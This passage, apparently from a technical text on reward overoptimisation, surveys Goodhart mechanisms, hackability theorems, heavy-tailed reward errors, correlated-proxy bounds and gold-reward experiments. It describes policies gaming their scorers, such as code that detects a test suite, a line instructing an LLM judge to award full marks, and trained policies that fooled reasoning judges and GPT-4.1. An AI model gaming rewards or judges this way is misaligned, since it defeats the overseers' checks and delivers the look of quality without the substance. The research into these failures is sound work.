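In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant proposed four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and later work on reward models often uses their names for these mechanisms. The first, regressional Goodhart, is the noise effect above. A response wins a best-of-16 selection partly because it is good and partly because the reward model happened to overrate it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, calls this the easiest kind to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. The correction gives a more accurate estimate of the winner's quality, but it doesn't change which response wins if every response has the same amount of noise.

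In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes responses outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on answers that improved with length. The policy then learns to write answers far longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer helps. They report that optimised policies in other experiments wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

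Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be both long and good. If the proxy therefore rewards length, a policy that learns to write longer answers without adding information will gain reward without improving quality.

Length appears in both examples, and an experiment could distinguish the two problems by padding short answers and asking people to rate them. The problem is extremal if moderate padding raises ratings but heavy padding doesn't, and causal if padding never raises them.

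According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), adversarial Goodhart occurs when adversaries try to game the chosen proxy. In post-training, the adversary would be the policy. It could write code that detects the test suite and returns the expected outputs, or add a line to its answer telling the LLM judge to award full marks. Gao and colleagues thought their models, from 2022 or earlier, were too weak for such strategies, and warned that the trends they measured might no longer hold once models were capable of them.

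These mechanisms are descriptions rather than theorems, and a single run can involve several at once. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, but they inferred this from the shape of their curves and did not test the mechanisms separately.

### Unhackable rewards

A developer might hope for a proxy that is safe however training optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how rarely one exists. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π' with

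$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Otherwise they are unhackable. A reward that gives every policy the same average is unhackable with respect to any other reward, so the paper calls it trivial and sets it aside.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it contains some policy and every slight variation of it. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. The theorem covers the set of all policies, the set of all nearly deterministic policies, and the set of all policies within some margin of the best one, so it doesn't help to consider only policies that are already good.

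Exact match can rank a worse policy above a better one even when it never ranks a worse response above a better one. Suppose that for the apple problem a right answer with working is worth 1, a bare right answer 0.8 and a wrong answer 0. Exact match gives them 1, 1 and 0. A policy that always gives the bare right answer therefore scores 1 on exact match, although its true value is 0.8. A policy that gives a right answer with working 90% of the time and a wrong answer the other 10% scores only 0.9, which is also its true value.

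The proof also relies on such mixtures. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Choosing between them with a biased coin gives a policy at every level in between. Any other policy π must tie with one of these mixtures under the first reward and with one under the second. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats π under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the rewards are hackable. If they never differ, the two rewards rank every policy the same way. (This argument covers policies that can toss the coin once and stick to the result. Skalse and colleagues need a longer one for policies that choose afresh at each step.)

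By contrast, for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave the same way, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It becomes hackable if the robot can randomise, because switching from cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic half the time to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy value from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the true value from 1.5 to 1.

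Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in importance also depends on their size. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 point is unhackable for the robot that can't randomise. If the last room is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because it scores the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above the last one alone. The same applies to a rubric that weights its criteria equally.

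When a developer chooses among ten saved versions of a model, the set of policies is finite, so the theorem guarantees that some imperfect but safe proxy exists, but not that the developer's proxy is one. Training can reach only a small subset of the possible policies, because there are far more possible responses than a network has weights. That subset contains no open set, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. A proxy can still be hackable without an open set, since two policies were enough to show that exact match is hackable.

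The definition is also very strict. It counts pairs of policies that training would never visit, and it treats a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward as being as bad as the reverse. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Later work has therefore studied how far optimisation can go before the true reward falls.

### Why the true reward rises first

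Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. For a single prompt, this is the probability of each response. A policy's average reward is a linear function of its occupancy measure, and the possible measures form a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a polygon or cube.

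Suppose the policy can write three notes to the neighbour. A padded friendly note has a proxy reward of 5 and a true value of 3, a concise friendly note has 4 on both, and a rude note has 0 on both. The possible policies form a triangle with one note at each corner. The policy starts in the middle, where each note has probability one third, and always moves in the direction that raises the average proxy reward fastest. For every 3 points of probability that the rude note loses, the padded note gains 2 and the concise note gains 1. When the rude note reaches zero, the padded note is at 5/9 and the concise one at 4/9. The average proxy reward has then risen from 3 to 4.56, and the average true value from 2.33 to 3.44.

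At this point the path reaches the edge of the triangle and has to turn. The only way left to raise the proxy is to replace the concise note with the padded one, which raises the proxy to 5 and lowers the true value to 3. The proxy ranked the two friendly notes in the wrong order from the start, but that mattered less while there was still a rude note to remove.

The same thing happens in larger problems. If the angle between the two reward functions is less than 90 degrees (after removing differences that no policy can affect), the first stretch of the path from a starting point inside the polytope raises both rewards. The path turns each time it hits a face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Training with a KL penalty makes the turn gradual but doesn't remove it. For the three notes, the formula for the optimal policy gives a true value of 2.96 at β = 4, which peaks at about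 3.27 near β = 1.25 and falls towards 3 as β approaches zero.

This picture also gives a rule for stopping. Suppose a developer knows only that the angle between the proxy R₁ and the true reward is at most θ. Moving from policy A to policy B could lower some true reward within that angle if and only if

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_B) - J_1(\pi_A)}{\lVert \eta_B - \eta_A \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

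where η is the occupancy measure and ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy as a vector, after the same removal. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved. In the example the angle is about 25 degrees and the right side is 1.57. The first stretch gains 3.74 per unit and the second only 0.71, so the rule stops at the edge, where the true value peaks. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping there would have cost the developer the last 0.44 points.

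Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. They built their proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward, so the 19.3% is weak evidence of how often a learned reward model or a test suite would fail.

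The bound on the angle is the hardest assumption to meet in language-model training. If the real angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection. The angle is a STARC distance, so it has the drawback of counting policies that write gibberish, and the occupancy measure of a language model is far too large to write down. Developers more often limit training with a KL budget. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the useful size of that budget to the amount of preference data.

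### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL penalty can protect the true reward depends on how common extreme errors are. At the KL-penalised optimum, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(X̂/β), up to a constant. This factor is the product of exp(X/β) and exp(Z/β), and if the error Z is independent of the true value X, the second part has no effect on the distribution of true values. The policy therefore reaches the same average true value as it would if trained on the true reward with the same β. With normal distributions, the true value rises by Var(X)/β and the proxy by (Var(X) + Var(Z))/β, so the ratio of the two increases is again the regression fraction.

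This argument requires the average of exp(Z/β) under the starting policy to be finite. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are the standard example. If Z is heavy-tailed, the average is infinite for every β, and the formula for the optimal policy no longer applies.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what can happen instead. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any target, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some policy beats the target and stays within that divergence. To build one, pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, leaving their relative probabilities alone. Those responses score at least t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL cost is roughly

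$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\hat X > t)}$$

For a gain of 10, the cost depends on the tail as follows:

| Tail of the proxy reward | Chance of a score above t | KL cost at t = 1,000 | KL cost at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | t⁻³ | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential | e⁻ᵗ | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Normal | about e^(-t²/2) | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

In the bottom right of the table, the penalty is too large for the trick to work. In the top right, the penalty is almost zero. That policy behaves normally except for one response in 100,000, which scores over a million. If true values are light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting policy has almost the same true value. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, because the optimisation has increased only the error in the score.

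The theorem shows that the training objective permits such a policy, but it doesn't show that training would find one. In the power-law example, the starting policy writes a response scoring over a million once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so training would almost certainly never sample one. Kwa and colleagues also think training is more likely to keep increasing both reward and KL divergence than to settle on a policy with almost no divergence.

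Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of random or model-written text looked roughly normal, though the result was ambiguous when the larger model scored random tokens. They then searched directly for token sequences that the larger model overrated. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search found no sign of rare extreme scores, but it covered too small a part of the possible texts to rule them out. An exact-match reward can't have a heavy tail, because it never exceeds 1. Clipping other rewards to a fixed range also removes the tail, but it causes errors when extreme outcomes matter, as they do for a trading agent whose profits come from a few huge gains.

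The effect of selecting responses by score, without a KL penalty, also depends on the tails of the error distribution. As the selection threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected responses grows without limit if the errors are independent and light-tailed enough. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the expected true value eventually falls back to the average for all responses. In that case, a fairly high score still suggests a good response, but an extremely high one suggests only a large error. In the same basic model, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Independent error can therefore make the true value decline as the score rises, provided the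 error isn't normally distributed.

Open reward models look light-tailed, and independent light-tailed errors shouldn't cause a decline, yet Gao and colleagues measured one. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors depend on quality. For example, suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy is exact except for responses with true values between -1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with variance 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But very high scores come almost entirely from overrated mediocre responses, so as the selection threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected responses ends up no higher than 1. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the law formally without assuming independence.

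### Proxies that correlate with the goal at the start

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) doesn't assume independence either. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal on the behaviour they have in mind. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the starting policy visits. Outside those states and actions, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount. In one of their examples, self-driving cars in a traffic simulator are rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles, which correlates with short journey times when people drive normally. The trained cars block the slip roads so that motorway traffic can move quickly, while the drivers behind them wait indefinitely.

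Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the starting policy. In the example of the three notes, the proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, and training past the edge overoptimises it. But the final true value of 3 is above the starting value of 2.33, so Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't call it reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes their definition as the less strict of the two, and proves that the proxies its method repairs are not hackable in this weaker sense.

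The correlation gives a guarantee that holds whatever the form of the errors. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the starting policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 - r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Training can raise the average of that remainder by at most √χ², where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average, over the new policy's behaviour, of the ratio between new and old probabilities, minus 1. Rearranging gives

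$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ² instead of KL divergence. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio and χ² with the ratio itself, so χ² increases much more when rare responses become more likely. The power-law policy with t = 1,000 has a KL divergence of only 0.15 but a χ² of about 100,000.

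For language models, the guarantee is often too weak to use. If training has made a typical response 100 times as likely as before, χ² is about 99. With r at 0.8, the proxy would then have to rise by 6 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. In the language model experiment, which used a larger reward model's score as the true reward, the starting policy scored 16.37 and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty gave 16.94. Both penalties prevented the drop, but the difference between them is smaller than the KL result's spread of 0.27 across five runs.

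Measuring r is easier than bounding an angle over all policies, because people can rate a sample of the starting policy's responses. But the result can mislead if the sample mixes prompts. Suppose the standard deviation of quality is 1 between prompt averages and 0.1 between responses to the same prompt. A reward model that gets every prompt's average right but reverses the order of the responses to each prompt still has a correlation of 0.98 with true quality. Since a policy can't choose its prompts, developers should subtract each prompt's average before they measure r.

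For a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt, penalising changes in the policy's choices is the same as penalising changes in the situations it reaches. But when an agent acts over many steps, small changes in each choice can add up to a large change in the situations it reaches. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy whose doses were close to the starting policy's still took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on choices alone can guarantee a gain in true reward, so they penalise changes in the occupancy measure instead. In the insulin simulation, training with the best penalty on choices left the true reward slightly below the starting policy's, while training with penalties on the occupancy measure raised it well above.

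Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the guarantee by training against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the same units, with g for the proxy gain, that worst case is

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

With r at 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.5, this bound guarantees a true gain of 0.38, compared with 0.33 from the earlier one. It still does not apply to a policy that does something the starting policy never does, because a correlation measured under the starting policy puts no limit on how bad that behaviour could be. Language models rarely meet this exception formally, since they give nearly every text some small probability. But a developer who estimates r from a few thousand samples learns nothing about responses that the starting policy writes once in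 a billion attempts.

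## Experiments in which the true objective is known

Heavy tails, errors that depend on quality and weak correlations would all show up in how the true reward changes as training raises the proxy reward. Measuring this change with human raters is expensive, because neighbouring points on the curve of true reward against proxy reward differ little and each needs many ratings. Simulated experiments replace the raters with a large scorer and define its output as the true reward.

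### The gold-reward design

Gao and colleagues built the setup that later experiments copy. Their gold scorer was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. It scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the researchers always labelled the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They collected 100,000 of these synthetic comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling in one set of runs and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, an older relative of GRPO) in another. They scored the results with the gold model but did not use it in the optimisation.

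Unlike human labels, these contain no careless mistakes or disagreement between annotators, so a gap between proxy and gold can only come from the limits of the proxy and its training data.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy of 12 million parameters chose the best of 10 responses, it picked the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 responses, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of -0.34. From 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model also scored this sentence above the correct answer. Results for single prompts vary erratically like this, and smooth curves appear only when researchers average over many prompts.

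### Putting the scores on one scale

Because reward-model scores have no fixed zero, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was 0. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation.

The proxies' scores also needed rescaling. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, gold-score gaps of 0.1 and 3 give preference probabilities of 52% and 95%, but the labels mark both preferences as certain, so proxies trained on them learn gaps of the wrong size. Gao and colleagues therefore computed the gold model's preference probabilities on a validation set and multiplied each proxy's scores by the factor that brought its predictions closest to those probabilities.

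They made these adjustments after the experiments. Making them earlier would not have changed the best-of-n results, because rescaling keeps the order of the responses. It probably would not have affected reinforcement learning either, because most runs had no KL penalty and the optimiser, Adam, compensates for the size of the loss.

### The rise and fall

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the average gold reward followed

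$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. In each formula α governs the climb and β the decline, and their values depend on the method and the proxy.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β - 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times its peak's KL divergence.

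If, for illustration, α were 1 and β were 0.2 for best-of-n, the peak would be at a KL divergence of 6.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n - (n - 1)/n, so reaching the peak would take about 1,400 samples per prompt, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Best-of-n therefore rarely gets far past its peak in practice. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced.

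Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10, and the formula predicted the result well. Few scaling formulas are tested on data collected after they were chosen. They tested the reinforcement learning formula less strictly, by fitting it to the early part of the runs and extending it to the rest. That formula also makes the curve infinitely steep at the start, so it can't be exactly right there. They kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed another parameter.

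They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. That is awkward for developers, who in practice can watch only the proxy.

Larger proxy reward models led to higher peak gold scores. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α fitted every proxy size and only β shrank as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy mainly postponed the decline. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while using four times as many different comparisons did.

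Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This comparison covers only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same gain, and also for the same amount of overoptimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A developer can therefore learn little about how to set a KL budget for reinforcement learning from one that suits best-of-n.

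A KL penalty worked like early stopping. Runs with different penalties all followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on it. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

They also worked out what should happen if developers collect fresh labels and train a new reward model partway through. Split the distance d into k equal stages, each with its own reward model, and assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The total is then

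$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta\, d \log k$$

so the extra stages add βd log k. The addition offsets part of the decline but leaves the α term alone, and Gao and colleagues interpret that term as containing the loss from ordinary noise. They did not test the prediction, and it must fail for large k, where each stage becomes too short for the formula to hold.

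The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven penalty strengths. In place of a gold reward, they used the win rate, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own. The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and under weak penalties it peaked after only a quarter of the training data. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data aren't evidence for the logarithm in particular. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once. Because the policy in DPO is also the reward model, this result fits Gao's finding about small proxies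 more than it contradicts the finding about policy size.

Rubric scores can also keep rising after the gold score starts to fall. In a run on medical questions in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score continued to rise to 72%, but the gold score had fallen from its peak by step 600. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

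### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The theory behind it treats post-training as choosing from a pool. The pool contains a very large number of responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given response relevant with probability p. The policy has access to the M comparisons and picks a relevant response, while staying within an average KL divergence of K from a starting policy whose choices don't depend on the rewards. The gain over the starting policy is then at most

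$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof establishes each half separately. For the KL half, a standard inequality bounds the average of any function f under the new policy by the KL divergence plus the log of the average of exp(f) under the old one. If f is t times the reward above the mean, for some positive t, the normal distribution makes the second term at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

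$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the tightest choice, t = √(2K)/σ, turns the right side into σ√(2K).

For the data half, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so picking an unseen response gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which has an expected value of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

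Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a factor of √2 of the upper bound when the budget is large. The policy compares every pair among roughly √(2M) responses, draws a random subset of about exp(K) relevant ones, and picks the highest-ranked. The same growth holds when the comparisons contain Bradley-Terry noise.

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. With p at 1 and no limit from K, using 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) raises the ceiling on gain by 37%, from 3.77σ to 5.16σ.

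This bound does not imply that the true reward falls. In the proof, the proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, so the policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward. Increasing K therefore can't lower the average true reward, and the gain levels off. A decline requires a proxy that departs from this ideal, as a trained network does.

The practical rule is to let K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget doesn't make full use of the data, and a larger one exposes the policy to more of the proxy's errors without raising the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, or, for best-of-n, about ten times as many samples. The rule doesn't give a starting budget, because nobody can measure p directly, so a developer would have to find a good budget at one dataset size and adjust from there.

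Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model from NVIDIA and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its labels. The proxies ranked 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest average gold reward across best-of-n settings. They fitted four curves to the results from ten dataset sizes. The table gives the share of variation that each curve explained for proxies trained on noiseless labels.

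| Proxy | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, best-of-n | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion, reweighting | 99.1% | 98.8% | 79.5% | 56.4% |

Reweighting gives each of the 8,192 responses a probability proportional to the exponential of its proxy score, which approximates the KL-regularised optimum. For the proxies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, √(log M) explained between 97.0% and 98.9% of the variation.

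So the gain certainly grows much more slowly than the data, but the evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. With noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but couldn't distinguish the two forms for the smallest. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

Several features of the experiment limit what it can confirm. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy by reinforcement learning, which uses KL divergence quite differently from best-of-n. They fitted the height of the peak, which doesn't test whether the best K itself follows log M. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit they attribute to M may therefore come from a wider variety of prompts. The gold scores also weren't normally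 distributed on the four prompts they examined, which makes the good fit more impressive but means the theory doesn't fully explain it.

### Judges that reason before they score

An LLM judge might be harder to exploit if it writes out its reasoning before giving a grade. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. The gold judge graded responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its grades.

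They trained two kinds of judge. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a grade directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and grades, and were then trained with GRPO, which rewarded grades close to the gold ones. Each judge supplied the reward for training three small policies (4 to 8 billion parameters) for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge graded each policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

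With non-reasoning judges, the curves repeated Gao's pattern. Most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold grades rose for a time and then dropped sharply. Larger judges delayed the drop and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the drop. The researchers then trained one policy with that judge and a KL penalty, at four weights between 0.001 and 0.1, and the gold grade still fell.

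With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training grades also climbed almost to the maximum, but the gold grades kept climbing too. The rise was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Based on the gold grades alone, using reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs. The policies had learned to write responses that got high grades from the judge without serving the user's request, and one policy did so consistently across 100 examples. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target the pattern, but it still graded the responses highly. The responses also misled GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard by comparing pairs of responses. GPT-4.1 scored an 8-billion-parameter policy above the benchmark's baseline on about 90% of creative writing prompts, which put the policy ahead of several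 much larger models from 2025. The policies from the other two starting models did not score as well there.

Further runs used different methods to train the judges. The table shows agreement with the gold judge as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold grade of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion | 87.8 | Rises, then falls sharply |
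| Non-reasoning, 14 billion, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, imitating gold reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, imitating gold reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, GRPO only | 86.0 | Shows the same reward hacking as with non-reasoning judges |

The judges in the third and fifth rows agree with the gold judge equally well but produced opposite gold curves. The fifth judge was not trained on the gold judge's reasoning. The most likely explanation is that a judge that imitates this reasoning also picks up its blind spots. A response that exploits the smaller judge would then also exploit the larger gold judge, so the gold curve would not show the exploit. Judges that imitated shorter reasoning also generally produced policies with lower gold grades.

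Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, report almost the reverse. Their gold judge was a 32-billion Qwen3 model that they had trained on votes for stories on Reddit, and it gave a verdict without any reasoning. Smaller judges learned from its verdicts and then trained policies by online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks the better one. Judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories. But answer-only judges produced policies with a higher peak gold rating in 7 of 8 matched settings. Their policies also held on to it better, losing an average of 60 rating points from peak to finish, compared with 130 for the policies of reasoning judges. (On this scale, which is the Elo system from chess, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.)

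The two experiments differ in task, algorithm and much else, so neither refutes the other. In both, the better-rated policies were trained with judges that reached their verdicts in the same way as the gold judge, using its reasoning in Liu's experiment and no reasoning in Raychev's. Raychev's reasoning judges had no gold reasoning to imitate, which makes them more like Liu's GRPO-only judges, and those also failed. Raychev and colleagues suggest that their answer-only judges may share preferences with the answer-only gold judge, but they did not test this.

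Their results on regularisation are another apparent conflict. Of five values for DPO's β, which acts as the KL penalty, the smallest gave the highest gold rating. But the recorded KL divergence in these runs stayed below about 1, and gold ratings were still improving as the policies moved away from the starting policy. If a penalty works like early stopping, it can only limit the gains of a policy whose gold rating hasn't yet peaked.

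### The gold scorer as a proxy

Gao and colleagues point out that overoptimisation can occur because the proxy differs from the gold labels or because the labels differ from what people want, and that their design covers only the first case. An ordinary project has both problems. The simulation rules out the second by treating the gold labels as correct by definition, so an answer about potholes can count as better than the correct answer.

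A fall in the gold score is therefore stronger evidence than a rise. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the proxy has failed to capture even a fixed, consistent target whose labels it was trained on, unless the gold scorer has begun to underrate good but unusual responses. When the gold score rises, the policy may have improved, or its outputs may exploit an error that both scorers share. Shared errors seem especially likely when the proxy is trained on the gold scorer's output.

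Researchers can check a gold scorer by comparing it with other scorers. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses two gold reward models, trained with the same recipe from different base models, which agree with each other on 91.4% of pairs. Three LLM judges from outside the experiment agree with the gold reward on 85% to 87%. This agreement supports the gold reward on the responses in those pairs, but training moves a policy towards responses unlike them. Raychev and colleagues compared their gold judge with a larger one from the same Qwen3 family on the outputs of trained policies. The larger judge preferred the outputs from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm the advantage that the gold judge had found. A second judge can also be misled along with the first, as Liu found with GPT-4.1, which, like gpt-oss-120b, comes from OpenAI.

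A gold scorer that is given one or two responses at a time will also miss faults that only appear across many. In one of Raychev's settings, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line when its gold score was highest.

The design also needs a gold scorer that is clearly more capable than the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model as gold for policies with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and for this reason switches to GPT-4.1 Nano for policies with about 3 billion. The policies in all these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. Developers of the largest models have no stronger scorer to use as gold, so applying the curves at that scale is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues also warned that policies could manipulate their scorers, and by 2026 an 8-billion-parameter policy was manipulating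 gpt-oss-120b.

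## Experiments that change only the scorer

In a gold-reward experiment, the proxy learns to copy the gold scorer, so the two are usually similar kinds of scorer. Developers must also choose between different kinds, such as a program, a reward model or a judge. To see how that choice affects a policy, researchers train several copies of one starting model, each with a different reward function, and keep the prompts and the algorithm the same. Any difference between the trained copies then comes from the scorer or from chance. Repeating each run with different random seeds shows how much is due to chance.

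Ideally, every scorer then grades every trained policy, so three scorers, each used to train one policy, give nine results. Training raises a policy's score on its own reward function almost by design, so the other scorers' results are more informative. The experiment also needs a grader that was not used to train any of the policies. Without one, each policy might come first on its own scorer, and nobody could tell which had improved most.

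### Three rewards on one small model

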